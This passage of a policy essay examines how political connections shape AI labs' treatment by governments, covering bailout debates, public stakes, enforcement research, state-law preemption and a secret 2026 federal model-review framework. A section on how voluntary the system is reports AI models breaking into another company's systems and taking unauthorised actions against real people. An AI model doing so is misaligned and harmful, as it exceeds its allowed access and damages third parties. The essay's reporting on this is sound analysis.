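Critics asked why taxpayers should take on that risk. Friar soon wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop. David Sacks, then the White House's lead on AI, said there would be "no federal bailout for AI" and that if one company failed, others would take its place (both statements are in Tangermann, *Trump Admin Says It’s Not Bailing Out the AI Industry*). Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. On 7 November, unnamed officials said the administration had no plans to consider a backstop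 (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar*, 2025).

OpenAI still wanted other federal help. Tom's Hardware noted that the company had proposed, in a policy document, making AI data centres eligible for incentives meant for American manufacturing. A tax credit is not a guarantee, so the proposal doesn't contradict Altman's denial, but a credit could be worth more. At 35%, the rate for chip factories, a credit on $10 billion of equipment would be worth $3.5 billion, while halving the spread in the earlier example would save $120 million a year on a debt of that size. However, a guarantee for one lab's debt would give that lab an advantage over its rivals, while a tax credit goes to every company that builds.

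The Senate Banking Committee (2025) published a letter in which its senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, asked the White House whether it planned to prop up AI companies. She pointed to the administration's close ties with AI executives and donors, including millions of dollars in gifts for Trump's new White House ballroom.

Lenders may not believe a promise of no bailout. A government can easily rule out a rescue in calm times, but in a crisis a rescue may look less harmful than a crash. Sacks stepped back from daily work on AI within months of making his promise, and a successor need not keep it. His argument about competition is stronger than his promise. If several labs offer similar models, the government can let one fail, and a new owner can take over its data centres and models.

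Albergotti (2025) argues in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout* that the technology industry has no equivalent of banks that are too big to fail, and that failure is normal in Silicon Valley. That was true when most start-ups were funded by investors who could afford to lose everything. It becomes less true as lenders take on more of the risk, because their losses can spread to the funds and institutions that supplied the money. Even so, a government worried about those losses spreading could protect the lenders and leave the lab's shareholders with nothing.

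By early December 2026, no government had rescued a frontier lab, but campaigners were arguing against future bailouts. Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment*, urged Democrats to refuse the industry a bailout, and Revolving Door Project's *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026) repeated the call on 20 November. Sherer, in *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, also wants policymakers to prepare to resist bailout demands. An early commitment to refuse bailouts would be useful if it made lenders less likely to expect a rescue, since companies would then borrow less recklessly. The campaigners' belief that the AI boom is a bubble about to burst is a forecast.

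### Federal loans, land and shares

The federal government supports the industry with money and land. In July 2025 the Department of Energy chose four federal sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where companies could build data centres and power plants. That November it lent $1 billion to the power company Constellation to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island, whose electricity Microsoft had already agreed to buy. These measures make it easier to build in general, and neither shows that a particular lab benefited from its political connections.

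The government has also become a shareholder. It acquired 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion in August 2025, and the stake was worth more than $50 billion by May 2026, according to Quartz (2026). By June 2026 it had invested in nearly a dozen companies, several of them in critical minerals (Miami Herald).

Trump then considered a public stake in the AI labs. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters on 5 June (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026: *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the public to own half. Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, pointed out that no legal mechanism existed for either plan.

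OpenAI reportedly spent more than a year talking with White House officials about its own offer to donate 1% to 5% of its shares to a "Public Wealth Fund" that would share AI profits with citizens (Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*). Altman's idea was for all the leading AI companies to give 5%, according to Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. Anthropic and the administration denied discussing a stake in Anthropic.

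On 28 September Trump ruled out nationalising the labs, but when *Time* asked why the government did not take shares in them, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that." *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reported no agreement with either company.

A donated stake differs from a bailout because no public money reaches the company. If the government bought new shares in a lab that was losing money, the purchase could in effect be a bailout.

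It is less obvious why a company would give away 5% of itself. At a valuation of about $1 trillion, the gift would cost OpenAI's shareholders $50 billion, and the company's value would have to rise by 5.3% to make up the loss. Cheaper borrowing couldn't justify that, because a saving of $600 million a year, even if it lasted for ever, is worth only $12 billion at an interest rate of 5%. A public stake may not make a rescue more likely either. Faccio and colleagues found that governments were more likely to rescue companies they had previously privatised, but a current government shareholding made no statistically significant difference.

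OpenAI may sincerely want to share the gains from AI, but it may also hope to win goodwill or head off a much larger claim such as Sanders's. If every leading lab gave the government the same share, none would gain an edge over the others, but all would have an ally that smaller developers lacked. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that 2% of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, which would give the government a financial reason to help the company grow. A safety rule that cut the company's value by a tenth would then cost the Treasury $6 billion.

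### Governments that back a national developer

Some governments openly support a domestic company. France's state investment bank, Bpifrance, owns shares in Mistral AI, the country's leading AI developer. President Emmanuel Macron has urged people to download Mistral's chatbot, and Cédric O, who was digital minister until 2022, became an early adviser and shareholder. Private money still matters more to the company. When Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML supplied €1.3 billion.

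Sacks's argument that other labs would take a failed lab's place doesn't work for a country with only one lab. So lenders to Mistral can reasonably expect more help from the French government than lenders to OpenAI can expect from the US government, even though Mistral is far smaller.

In the Gulf, the state or the ruling family often controls AI companies, so their political connections come with ownership. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates and a brother of its president, chairs the AI company G42. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, which Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched in May 2025. Gulf states also gained a financial interest in American labs while the US government was still discussing whether to take one. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company that G42 helped to found, has invested in OpenAI and xAI, and Qatar's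 sovereign wealth fund has invested in Anthropic.

China spreads its support more widely. State investors set up a fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion) for AI in January 2025, and the city investment funds of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu bought stakes in the developer Zhipu soon afterwards. But a private hedge fund had financed DeepSeek, the Chinese lab that most alarmed American investors that winter.

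## Lawmaking and enforcement

A company can gain by persuading lawmakers to write a law differently for everyone, or by escaping a law that its rivals still have to obey. Escaping the law gives it a direct advantage, but changing the law for everyone helps it against its rivals only if the law costs them more.

Suppose a new rule costs a large lab $50 million a year. The rule is harder on its smaller rivals, and some of their customers move to the lab, which adds $30 million to its profit. The lab is still $20 million worse off than with no rule, so it has reason to oppose the rule. If an official exempts the lab, it saves the $50 million, keeps the new customers and ends up $30 million better off than with no rule. A lab that had to obey a rule would want it only if the customers it gained were worth more than the cost of obeying.

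### Lighter penalties

Regulators can't pursue every violation, so they choose which companies to investigate and how hard to punish them. Politicians can influence those choices, because Congress sets the agencies' budgets and some officials hope for a later job with a politician or a lobbying firm.

Heitz, Wang and Wang (2021), in *Corporate Political Connections and Favorable Environmental Regulatory Enforcement*, looked for this influence in enforcement of the Clean Air Act, the main US law on air pollution, between 1980 and 2010. They used the close-election method, calculating how often the candidates each firm backed won races decided by less than five percentage points. Firms whose candidates won more often polluted no less, and the Environmental Protection Agency investigated them just as often, but they received fewer penalties and paid less. A one-standard-deviation rise in the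 share of races won, roughly from 57% to 89%, was associated with penalties about 4.4% lower the next year.

Penalties averaged about $777,000 per firm per year, so a 4.4% cut saves a firm only about $34,000. The 4.4% estimate is uncertain because firms received no penalty in at least 88% of the yearly records, and its size depends on how researchers treat those zeros. The direction is more certain, since the pattern appears in federal penalties, state penalties and settlements. The pattern was stronger when the politician had seniority or sat on a committee that dealt with the agency, and when the firm had its headquarters in the politician's state.

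Heitz and colleagues also report that ties to winning Republicans lowered penalties and ties to winning Democrats did not, but the evidence for this difference is weak. Their estimates for the total amount paid are almost identical for the two parties, and the Republican estimate only just meets a lenient threshold for statistical significance.

Securities law shows a similar pattern. *Political connections and SEC enforcement* (Correia, 2014) found that companies with long-standing political ties through donations and lobbying were less likely to face action from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, and paid lower penalties when they did. The study examined more than 7,300 cases from 1996 to 2006 in which a company corrected its published accounts, a common trigger for prosecution. An extra $1 million in PAC donations over five years was associated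 with half the chance of prosecution, according to the International Business Times. Money paid to lobbyists who had once worked at the SEC helped more than other lobbying.

Correia's companies chose how much to spend, so selection could explain part of her result. One form of selection works against it, though. Steel's *Lobbying Against Enforcement* found that companies raise their lobbying spending by about 32% once the SEC starts investigating them. That should make heavy spenders look like frequent targets, but Correia found the opposite.

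Another part of the SEC treats connected companies more strictly. Its staff review companies' annual reports and send letters asking about anything doubtful. Heese, Khan and Ramanna (2017), in *Is the SEC captured?*, found that companies that made political donations had a 38.5% chance of receiving a letter, compared with 33.7% for similar companies that made none. The reviews of connected companies also covered more issues and involved more senior staff. Heese and colleagues think the staff treat political activity as a warning sign and get problems fixed early, which might explain some of the missing prosecutions.

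They also point out that the SEC's commissioners, who are political appointees, vote on prosecutions but not on letters. This can't explain why connected companies receive more letters, but it fits the results on air pollution, where connected firms were investigated as often as others but punished more lightly. Connections seem to matter most at the last step, when an official with something to lose decides on the penalty.

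### Exemptions from the China tariffs

In 2018 the Trump administration began imposing tariffs on Chinese goods. By September 2019 they covered nearly all of the $550 billion that the United States imported from China each year, at an average rate of about 20%. Importers could ask the Office of the US Trade Representative to exempt a product. The office said it would consider the harm to American interests, whether the product was available outside China, and whether it was important to China's industrial strategy.

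In *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, Fotak, Lee and colleagues (2024) studied 7,015 applications for tariff exemptions, of which 14.6% were approved. They measured donations and lobbying in the 2016 election cycle, at least two years before the tariffs, so companies are unlikely to have spent the money to win exemptions. Companies that had given one standard deviation more to Republicans were 3.94 percentage points more likely to be approved. Those that had given one standard deviation more to Democrats were 3.40 points less likely, and those that had spent one standard deviation more on lobbying were 2.15 points more likely. Applications that met the official criteria also did better, so the process was not wholly political.

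The penalty for giving to Democrats is the most telling result. Lobbying might help importers by giving officials useful facts, but an importer's donation to the other party does not reduce what officials know about its product.

Each approval raised the value of a typical company in the sample by about $51 million, judging by its share price. The average applicant filed about 19 applications. Fotak and colleagues therefore estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in Republican donations was worth about $39 million to a company.

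Companies that hired lobbyists who worked for the Trump administration, either before or after their lobbying, also won more exemptions, but donors to Trump's first inauguration did not. Altman's $1 million donation to the second inauguration may therefore have bought less than critics assume, although exemptions are only one kind of favour.

The same administration also ran an exemption process for its steel and aluminium tariffs, where Fotak and colleagues found no link between political spending and approval. The Commerce Department published those applications and invited public comments, and an inspector general oversaw the process. Applications for the China exemptions were also public, but according to Fotak and colleagues neither Congress nor any regulator effectively oversaw the decisions. They attribute the difference in results to the stronger oversight of the steel and aluminium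 process, which is probably part of the explanation. But the department also approved about 89% of the steel and aluminium requests they studied, so companies had little to gain from political favours.

Officials may have been rewarding Republican areas as well as Republican donors. Lopatin, Mendoza and Westenberg found in *Section 301 and politics* that companies in counties with a higher Republican vote were more likely to win approval. Fotak and colleagues' main results held when they repeated their analysis without applications from the states most likely to distort it. But their evidence comes from a single administration, though its president is now back in office.

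An AI lab is in the same position as those importers whenever one office can grant or refuse it something valuable without effective oversight. The tariff study also suggests why a lab might build ties to both parties. If officials punish donors to their opponents, ties to only one party become a liability when the other wins.

### Whether industries get the rules they want

In 1971 the Chicago economist George Stigler made the best-known argument that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves and that it works mainly for their benefit. Each company has far more at stake than each customer. If a rule moves $5 a year from each of 100 million customers to five companies, no customer loses enough to fight it, but each company gains $100 million a year. Regulators also depend on companies for expertise. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that this dependence is greatest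 in fast-moving fields such as AI, where companies can present their own internal practices as the standard everyone should meet.

The theory's main weakness is that it treats a benefit as proof of influence. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist, argued in ProMarket (2021) that Stigler took an industry's gain from a rule as evidence that the industry had shaped it. An industry can also gain by luck, or from a rule that serves the public. Cary Coglianese, another contributor to ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022), objects that the theory can't easily explain why the United States scrapped its controls on airlines and trucking in the 1970s and 1980s, if those controls protected the incumbents. The theory also has trouble explaining why regulation begins, since industries have often opposed new rules, as ProMarket notes.

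AI regulation is at that early stage, so a rule that suits Anthropic or OpenAI is poor evidence of capture on its own. It matters more who asked for the rule, who opposed it, and whether it would have been the same without them.

### The fight over state AI laws

Most American fights over AI rules have been about which level of government should write them. Federal law can override, or preempt, state law. Companies want preemption because state legislatures have been much busier than Congress. Dickinson cites a count of about 1,000 AI bills in state and federal legislatures in the first four months of 2025.

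In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI as part of a large budget bill. Supporters of the moratorium warned that the United States would otherwise lose the AI race to China, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025). The Senate removed it from the bill by 99 votes to 1. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

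The case for preemption is stronger than its critics usually admit. Complying with fifty different state laws is mostly a fixed cost, so a single national rule would help small developers most. But the 2025 moratorium would have removed state rules without putting a national one in their place. Preemption also moves decisions to Washington, where the labs' lobbying, hiring and personal ties are concentrated, and away from state legislators, over whom a lab close to the president has less influence.

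OpenAI's position on AI regulation has changed considerably. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license AI models above a certain capability level. The same month, Reuters reported that OpenAI might leave the European Union if the bloc's AI rules were too strict. By March 2025 the company had told the White House that the United States faced "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030", a warning that Abiri quotes as part of the industry's case against regulation. Brockman later became one of the largest donors to Leading the Future, which wants light regulation.

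OpenAI's leaders may have changed their minds or adapted to a new president who dislikes regulation. Either way, a company that wanted licences to keep out newcomers would have had good reason to keep asking for them as competition grew.

Anthropic has also asked for weaker regulation than its public image would suggest. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and the companies' outside evaluators would not need a licence. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state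 laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

The criticism is fair. Anthropic gave $40 million to a group that supports stronger safeguards while privately proposing a high bar for government action. A company may draft a modest bill because it expects nothing stronger to pass. Requiring a court's approval would protect every lab from the kind of punishment Anthropic received from the Pentagon, but it would also shield Anthropic from a justified order to stop.

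### How labs reach policymakers

Laws alone don't reveal how companies influenced the process that produced them. To study that influence, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024 for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* The experts came from government, universities and advocacy groups in the United States and Europe, and none were current staff of companies that develop general-purpose AI.

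| Channel of influence | Interviews that raised it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, by deciding which problems get attention | 15 |
| Direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Funding or steering academic research | 10 |
| Controlling what the public and officials know about AI systems | 9 |
| The prestige of technical experts and executives | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |
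| Donations and gifts | 4 |

Quieter channels of influence ranked highest. Companies told officials that regulation would hand victory to China, or released flattering examples of AI use while withholding details of how they trained their models. One interviewee described officials who wanted to be close to "the cool tech CEO". Two others cited Cédric O, a former French digital minister and Mistral shareholder, who lobbied for a provision that would have exempted Mistral from requirements in the EU's AI Act.

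Most of the experts feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none, but most did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. Only three discussed companies using rules against competitors.

Some of these findings still hold. The argument about China dominated the filings that OpenAI and Google sent to the White House in 2025, and Google wrote that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition. The finding on donations is the most out of date. Only four interviews treated them as important, but AI companies, executives and investors have since put more than $180 million into election groups. Wei and colleagues also set private threats aside as less relevant to the United States. Leading the Future's campaign against Bores was public and legal, but it could affect other legislators in much the same way as a private threat.

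One expert's reason for dismissing the idea that labs wanted regulation to keep out competitors is also out of date. The expert argued that AI developers had little to protect because they had not yet turned their products into successful businesses, but Anthropic alone now takes in almost $17 billion a quarter.

When federal agencies consider a rule, they usually invite written comments from anyone, and these become part of the public record. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Among comments of the same length, those from businesses cited less evidence than the rest. Universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more research and law.

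Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone provide little evidence that companies control what regulators know. Their conclusion is sound but narrow, because they counted citations and did not test whether agencies followed the advice. A lab's most valuable information, such as how an unreleased model behaves in its own tests, also has no published source to cite. The interviews suggest that companies share such information privately or keep it to themselves. Together, the two studies suggest that public comments are one of the fairer parts of the process.

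### Do labs want safety rules in order to shut out rivals?

Critics of safety laws often argue that the big labs support them because small competitors couldn't afford to comply. One of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed described a subtler version, in which a large company asks the government to turn the company's existing practices into law. The company then has little new to do, while its competitors have to catch up.

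The charge is weakest when it concerns small developers, because the safety laws that Anthropic has endorsed mostly spare them. California's law on frontier AI, passed in September 2025, puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. If those duties cost $20 million a year, a developer just above the threshold would pay 4% of its revenue, and Anthropic, at its current revenue rate, would pay about 0.03%. That is a real difference, but it would rarely decide whether the smaller company survived. Another expert in the 2024 interviews similarly said that regulatory barriers to entry hardly matter when training a model costs billions of dollars.

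A revenue limit that exempts small developers doesn't fully protect them, because legislators can lower it later and some rules burden a type of developer regardless of size. For example, a law that made developers responsible for every later use of their models would be hardest on those who release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because these developers can't withdraw a model after releasing it.

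Anthropic's defenders often point next to opposition from other labs. If safety rules protected incumbents, OpenAI should welcome them, yet its president has helped pay for the campaign against them. This counters the claim that all the big labs want regulation to keep newcomers out, but not the suspicion that Anthropic wants rules that would burden OpenAI more than itself, because OpenAI would fight such rules too. That suspicion is not very convincing for reporting duties, since both companies already publish policies on how they test for dangerous capabilities and neither would have to start from nothing. A rule that required particular tests or delayed releases could divide them much more.

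Anthropic's leaked bill also fits poorly with the charge that the company wants to use regulation as a barrier to competitors. Such a company would want strict duties that it could meet and others couldn't, but the draft made it hard for the government to stop any lab's model and didn't require evaluators to be licensed. If the bill was self-serving, it helped Anthropic by keeping rules light for all the large developers, which is what most of the interviewees had feared.

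OpenAI made the clearest request for a rule against a named rival. In its March 2025 letter to the White House, the company described the Chinese lab DeepSeek as "state-controlled" and recommended that the US government ban its models, as Dickinson reports. OpenAI cited national security, and the concern may be sincere. But a ban would also remove a competitor whose open-weight models customers can run without paying OpenAI. Anthropic, Google and every other American developer would also benefit from losing that rival.

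## Government approval of frontier models and the entry of new developers

In 2026 the Trump administration began deciding, case by case, when American labs could release their most capable models and who could use them first. It did not publish its criteria. Congress, by contrast, makes laws in public, and even companies that opposed a law can read it.

Political connections are more valuable to AI labs when the government doesn't publish its criteria for approving models. Suppose a new model would earn its developer $10 million a day, and the government wants evidence before release that the model won't help hackers. If officials publish their test, any developer can run it, fix whatever fails and get approval in, say, ten days, whether or not it knows an official. If officials keep the test secret, a lab whose staff know the reviewers can phone them, learn what worries them and still get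 approval in ten days. A lab without contacts has to submit its model, wait for a refusal, guess the reason and try again. If that takes 40 days, the connected lab's 30-day advantage is worth $300 million.

In this example, officials answer calls from people they know, and nobody is corrupt. Such access may partly explain why, in Akcigit and colleagues' Italian data, fewer new firms entered markets with many politically connected incumbents, especially in the most bureaucratic industries.

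Waiting for approval also hurts a start-up more than a large lab. A start-up that spends $15 million a month and has $45 million left uses up a third of its remaining money during a 30-day delay, while a large lab can keep selling its previous model as it waits.

### The June order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws in software that the company kept it from the public. The model alarmed the Trump White House, which had spent its first year dismantling Biden's AI safety rules, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. Officials soon briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on plans to vet new models. According to Tech Policy Press, some officials publicly compared the idea to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines.

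The White House shelved a first draft of the order in May, and Trump signed a revised version on 2 June. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before release. The signed order reduced this to 30, and some industry officials had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026). Industry therefore got much of what it asked for, although a shorter wait helps every developer that goes through a review.

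Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Developers may then choose to give the government early access. They also work with the government to pick trusted partners, the organisations that can use a new model before its general release.

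The order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A standard clause also gives nobody a right to enforce the order in court, so a company left off the partner list couldn't sue under it. Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman, complained that companies could still release powerful models without meaningful review, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*.

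### The export controls on Anthropic

Ten days later, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Mythos 5 or to Fable 5, a related model that the company had just released to the public. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States as well as those abroad (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, according to GovCon Wire, so it switched both models off for everyone.

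The Commerce Department did not publish the order or its reasons for issuing it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* suggests the department probably relied on a 2018 law that lets it tell a company privately that it needs an export licence. Commerce had often sent such letters about chip sales to China, but never one this broad.

According to Anthropic, officials were worried about reported ways to "jailbreak" the models, or get around their safeguards against misuse. The company said the weaknesses were minor and that other labs' models shared them. Just Security could not establish why the government had singled out Anthropic, and noted speculation that the company's dispute with the Pentagon was the reason.

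In late June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026). The administration lifted the controls on 30 June, and customers regained access to Fable 5 the next day, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic promised closer cooperation, including access to models before release. Commerce kept the power to withdraw access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*.

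Fable was unavailable for 18 days. Anthropic probably lost much less in sales than the roughly $3.3 billion it takes in over 18 days at its third-quarter rate, because Fable was only one of its models and its revenue was lower in June.

### OpenAI's limited release

On 26 June OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 but, at the government's request, offered it only to a small group of partners. The company had been showing officials the model for a month, and Altman had held meetings at the White House in early June. Even so, it had not expected the government to approve each customer or limit the launch to around 20 partners, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). In its announcement, OpenAI wrote more mildly that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, and added that such a process should not become the long-term default. OpenAI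 released the model broadly on 9 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Government's method | Export control order | Request |
| Stage | After release | Before release |
| Who had access meanwhile | At first nobody, later selected US organisations (Mythos 5 only) | About 20 partners |
| Time until general access | 18 days (Fable 5) | 13 days |

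OpenAI had warmer relations with the administration and got gentler treatment, as one would expect if connections mattered. But officials would also naturally make a request before launch if a company had been showing them its model for weeks, and withdrawing a model that customers already use does more damage than postponing one. The two waits differed by only five days, so if OpenAI's ties helped, they affected how the government acted more than how long it took.

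### Gold Eagle and the trusted partners

The June order also called for a clearinghouse for software flaws, which the government launched in July under the name Gold Eagle. Companies and agencies send it the vulnerabilities they find, and it checks them, avoids duplicate scanning and decides which ones defenders should fix first. The announcement does not mention approving anyone's access to AI models (White House, 2026).

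That same week, CNBC reported that the administration was taking over decisions about which organisations could use Anthropic's and OpenAI's most powerful models. Until then, Anthropic had chosen Mythos users through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had a similar initiative called Daybreak. One of CNBC's sources said that Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. A White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that participation was "voluntary".

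The official's denial is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's June letter, in which the government decided who could use Mythos 5. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* also reports that Anthropic gave selected American organisations access after "the US government's approval". But that approval came through export law, and the claim that Gold Eagle itself now approves partner lists rests on unnamed sources.

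Being on the list can be a large advantage. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* suggested that membership might be one of the "hottest tickets in corporate America". A bank that gets a powerful model a month before its competitors can find and fix its own security flaws first. A security start-up without early access has to compete with companies that have it. The June order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as possible users, so a fair list could help small organisations. But a small bank can't tell whether it qualifies if nobody publishes the criteria.

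### The framework nobody outside can read

The administration finished its framework for reviewing models by the 1 August deadline and briefed companies on it three days later. It did not plan to publish the framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended the meetings.

Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models, whose developers keep the trained parameters private, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define either term. During a review of up to 30 days, the model would sit in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and the developer's own employees would have limited access. Officials from several agencies would carry out the review, an arrangement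 that suits a lab with former officials on its staff.

Accounts of who attended differ. *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and "a variety of smaller companies". *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) cites a Semafor report that the White House generally left out smaller and open-source developers. Both accounts can be true if only a few small firms attended.

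Companies that missed the briefing may not volunteer for a review because they don't know what it involves, according to Semafor. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent to Trump on 9 September, more than two dozen groups urged him to publish the framework. The groups, which ranged from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, warned that sharing it only with the largest companies could "enable regulatory capture".

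The White House did not answer Semafor's question about its reasons for secrecy. Keeping the hacking test secret makes obvious sense, since a published version would let developers train their models to pass it and show foreign intelligence services what the government looks for. The coalition accepted that some parts might need to stay confidential. But this argument doesn't apply to the procedure, because hackers would gain nothing useful from knowing who makes the decision, how long it takes and how a company can object.

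The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Later that month, Trump and technology executives signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary safety commitments. On 3 December, his AI task force met six of the companies behind it: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and set dates in January for standards on internal controls, according to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. None of the six is new or small, so large companies will have influenced the standards before smaller ones that may later have to meet them.

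### How voluntary the system is

The administration has good reason to worry about these models. In July OpenAI confirmed that its models had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and Anthropic later reported three similar incidents. In its own tests, the UK's AI Security Institute counted 19 unauthorised actions by the two labs' models against real people and organisations. A White House spokesman defended the controls on Anthropic as part of balancing innovation against national security, according to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*.

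Critics reply that the system is voluntary in name only. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government's steps together amount to licensing, though none does alone. After the controls on Anthropic, every other lab knew what the government could do to a model it disliked. The centre is a left-leaning think tank, but Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute also calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

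The centre warns that the president could show favouritism, for example by holding back one company's model while letting a rival his family has invested in release its own, or by giving early access to the Republican Party but not the Democrats. It offers no evidence that either has happened, and concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

The order is legally voluntary, and the government is not known to have punished any lab for refusing a review. Anthropic could not have refused to join the framework in June, because the framework did not yet exist. But Commerce can withdraw a model overnight under a different law, so a leading lab takes a serious risk if it declines. A company whose models are well behind the best has much more freedom to ignore the system.

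### What a new developer faces

California's safety law exempts low-revenue companies from its strictest requirements, but the federal framework classifies models by capability. According to Axios' sources, many companies with less advanced systems will probably fall outside it. A start-up would therefore face no review until its models caught up with the leaders', and would then face review regardless of its size.

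Government reviews can give a large lab an advantage over a small developer even if the lab has no political connections. If preparing for reviews cost $20 million a year in secure computers, access logs, testers and lawyers, a lab with $20 billion in revenue could recover the money by raising its prices 0.1%. A developer with $50 million in revenue would have to raise its prices 40%.

The $20 million is an invented figure, and revenue is not always the right comparison. A start-up with hardly any sales that has raised $2 billion to train a frontier model could pay the bill with 1% of its funds. The burden is heaviest on companies with neither large revenue nor rich investors, which are unlikely to train a frontier model anyway. Governments can also reduce the burden. A fee of 0.1% of revenue would cost the two companies $20 million and $50,000, and an agency could provide the secure computers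 itself.

A newcomer also lacks the security clearance that took Anthropic 18 months to get. Because the hacking test is classified, a lab with cleared staff can probably discuss a disappointing result with officials in more detail than one without. The order lets agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", which again leaves the choice to officials.

Government decisions also affect who gets chips and power. Companies selected for a federal programme to promote American AI exports receive faster reviews of export licences and priority for federal credit. Paul Lekas, of the Software and Information Industry Association, said that the administration's treatment of Anthropic had "a flavor of picking winners and losers", and that he hoped the administration would promote American companies consistently. Developers abroad depend even more on the Commerce Department, which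 can require a licence for the chips they need. Trump backed a rapid expansion of data centres when he signed the Accord, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Faster construction mostly helps companies that can already afford to build.

Money and industry contacts still seem to matter more than political ties for getting chips. In the week of the August briefing, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and three other senior researchers were leaving to start an AI company called Discovery Loop. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that its investors include Google's parent, Alphabet, which is also providing computing resources for at least the first year. Few founders have contacts like Dean's, which were in Silicon Valley rather than Washington.

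### Competition from open-weight models

Rivals that release open-weight models don't need permission, because the administration's framework leaves those models out. According to Axios, it includes a statement that nothing in it should restrict open models after their release. The government also couldn't recall a downloaded copy the way it recalled Fable.

People who work with open models disagree about whether the exemption helps them. Nolan reports both the argument that companies trying to catch up will face fewer obstacles and the fear that customers will prefer closed models because the government has reviewed them. Hospitals and banks might have that preference, but a software company that wants a cheap model on its own computers probably cares much less about government review.

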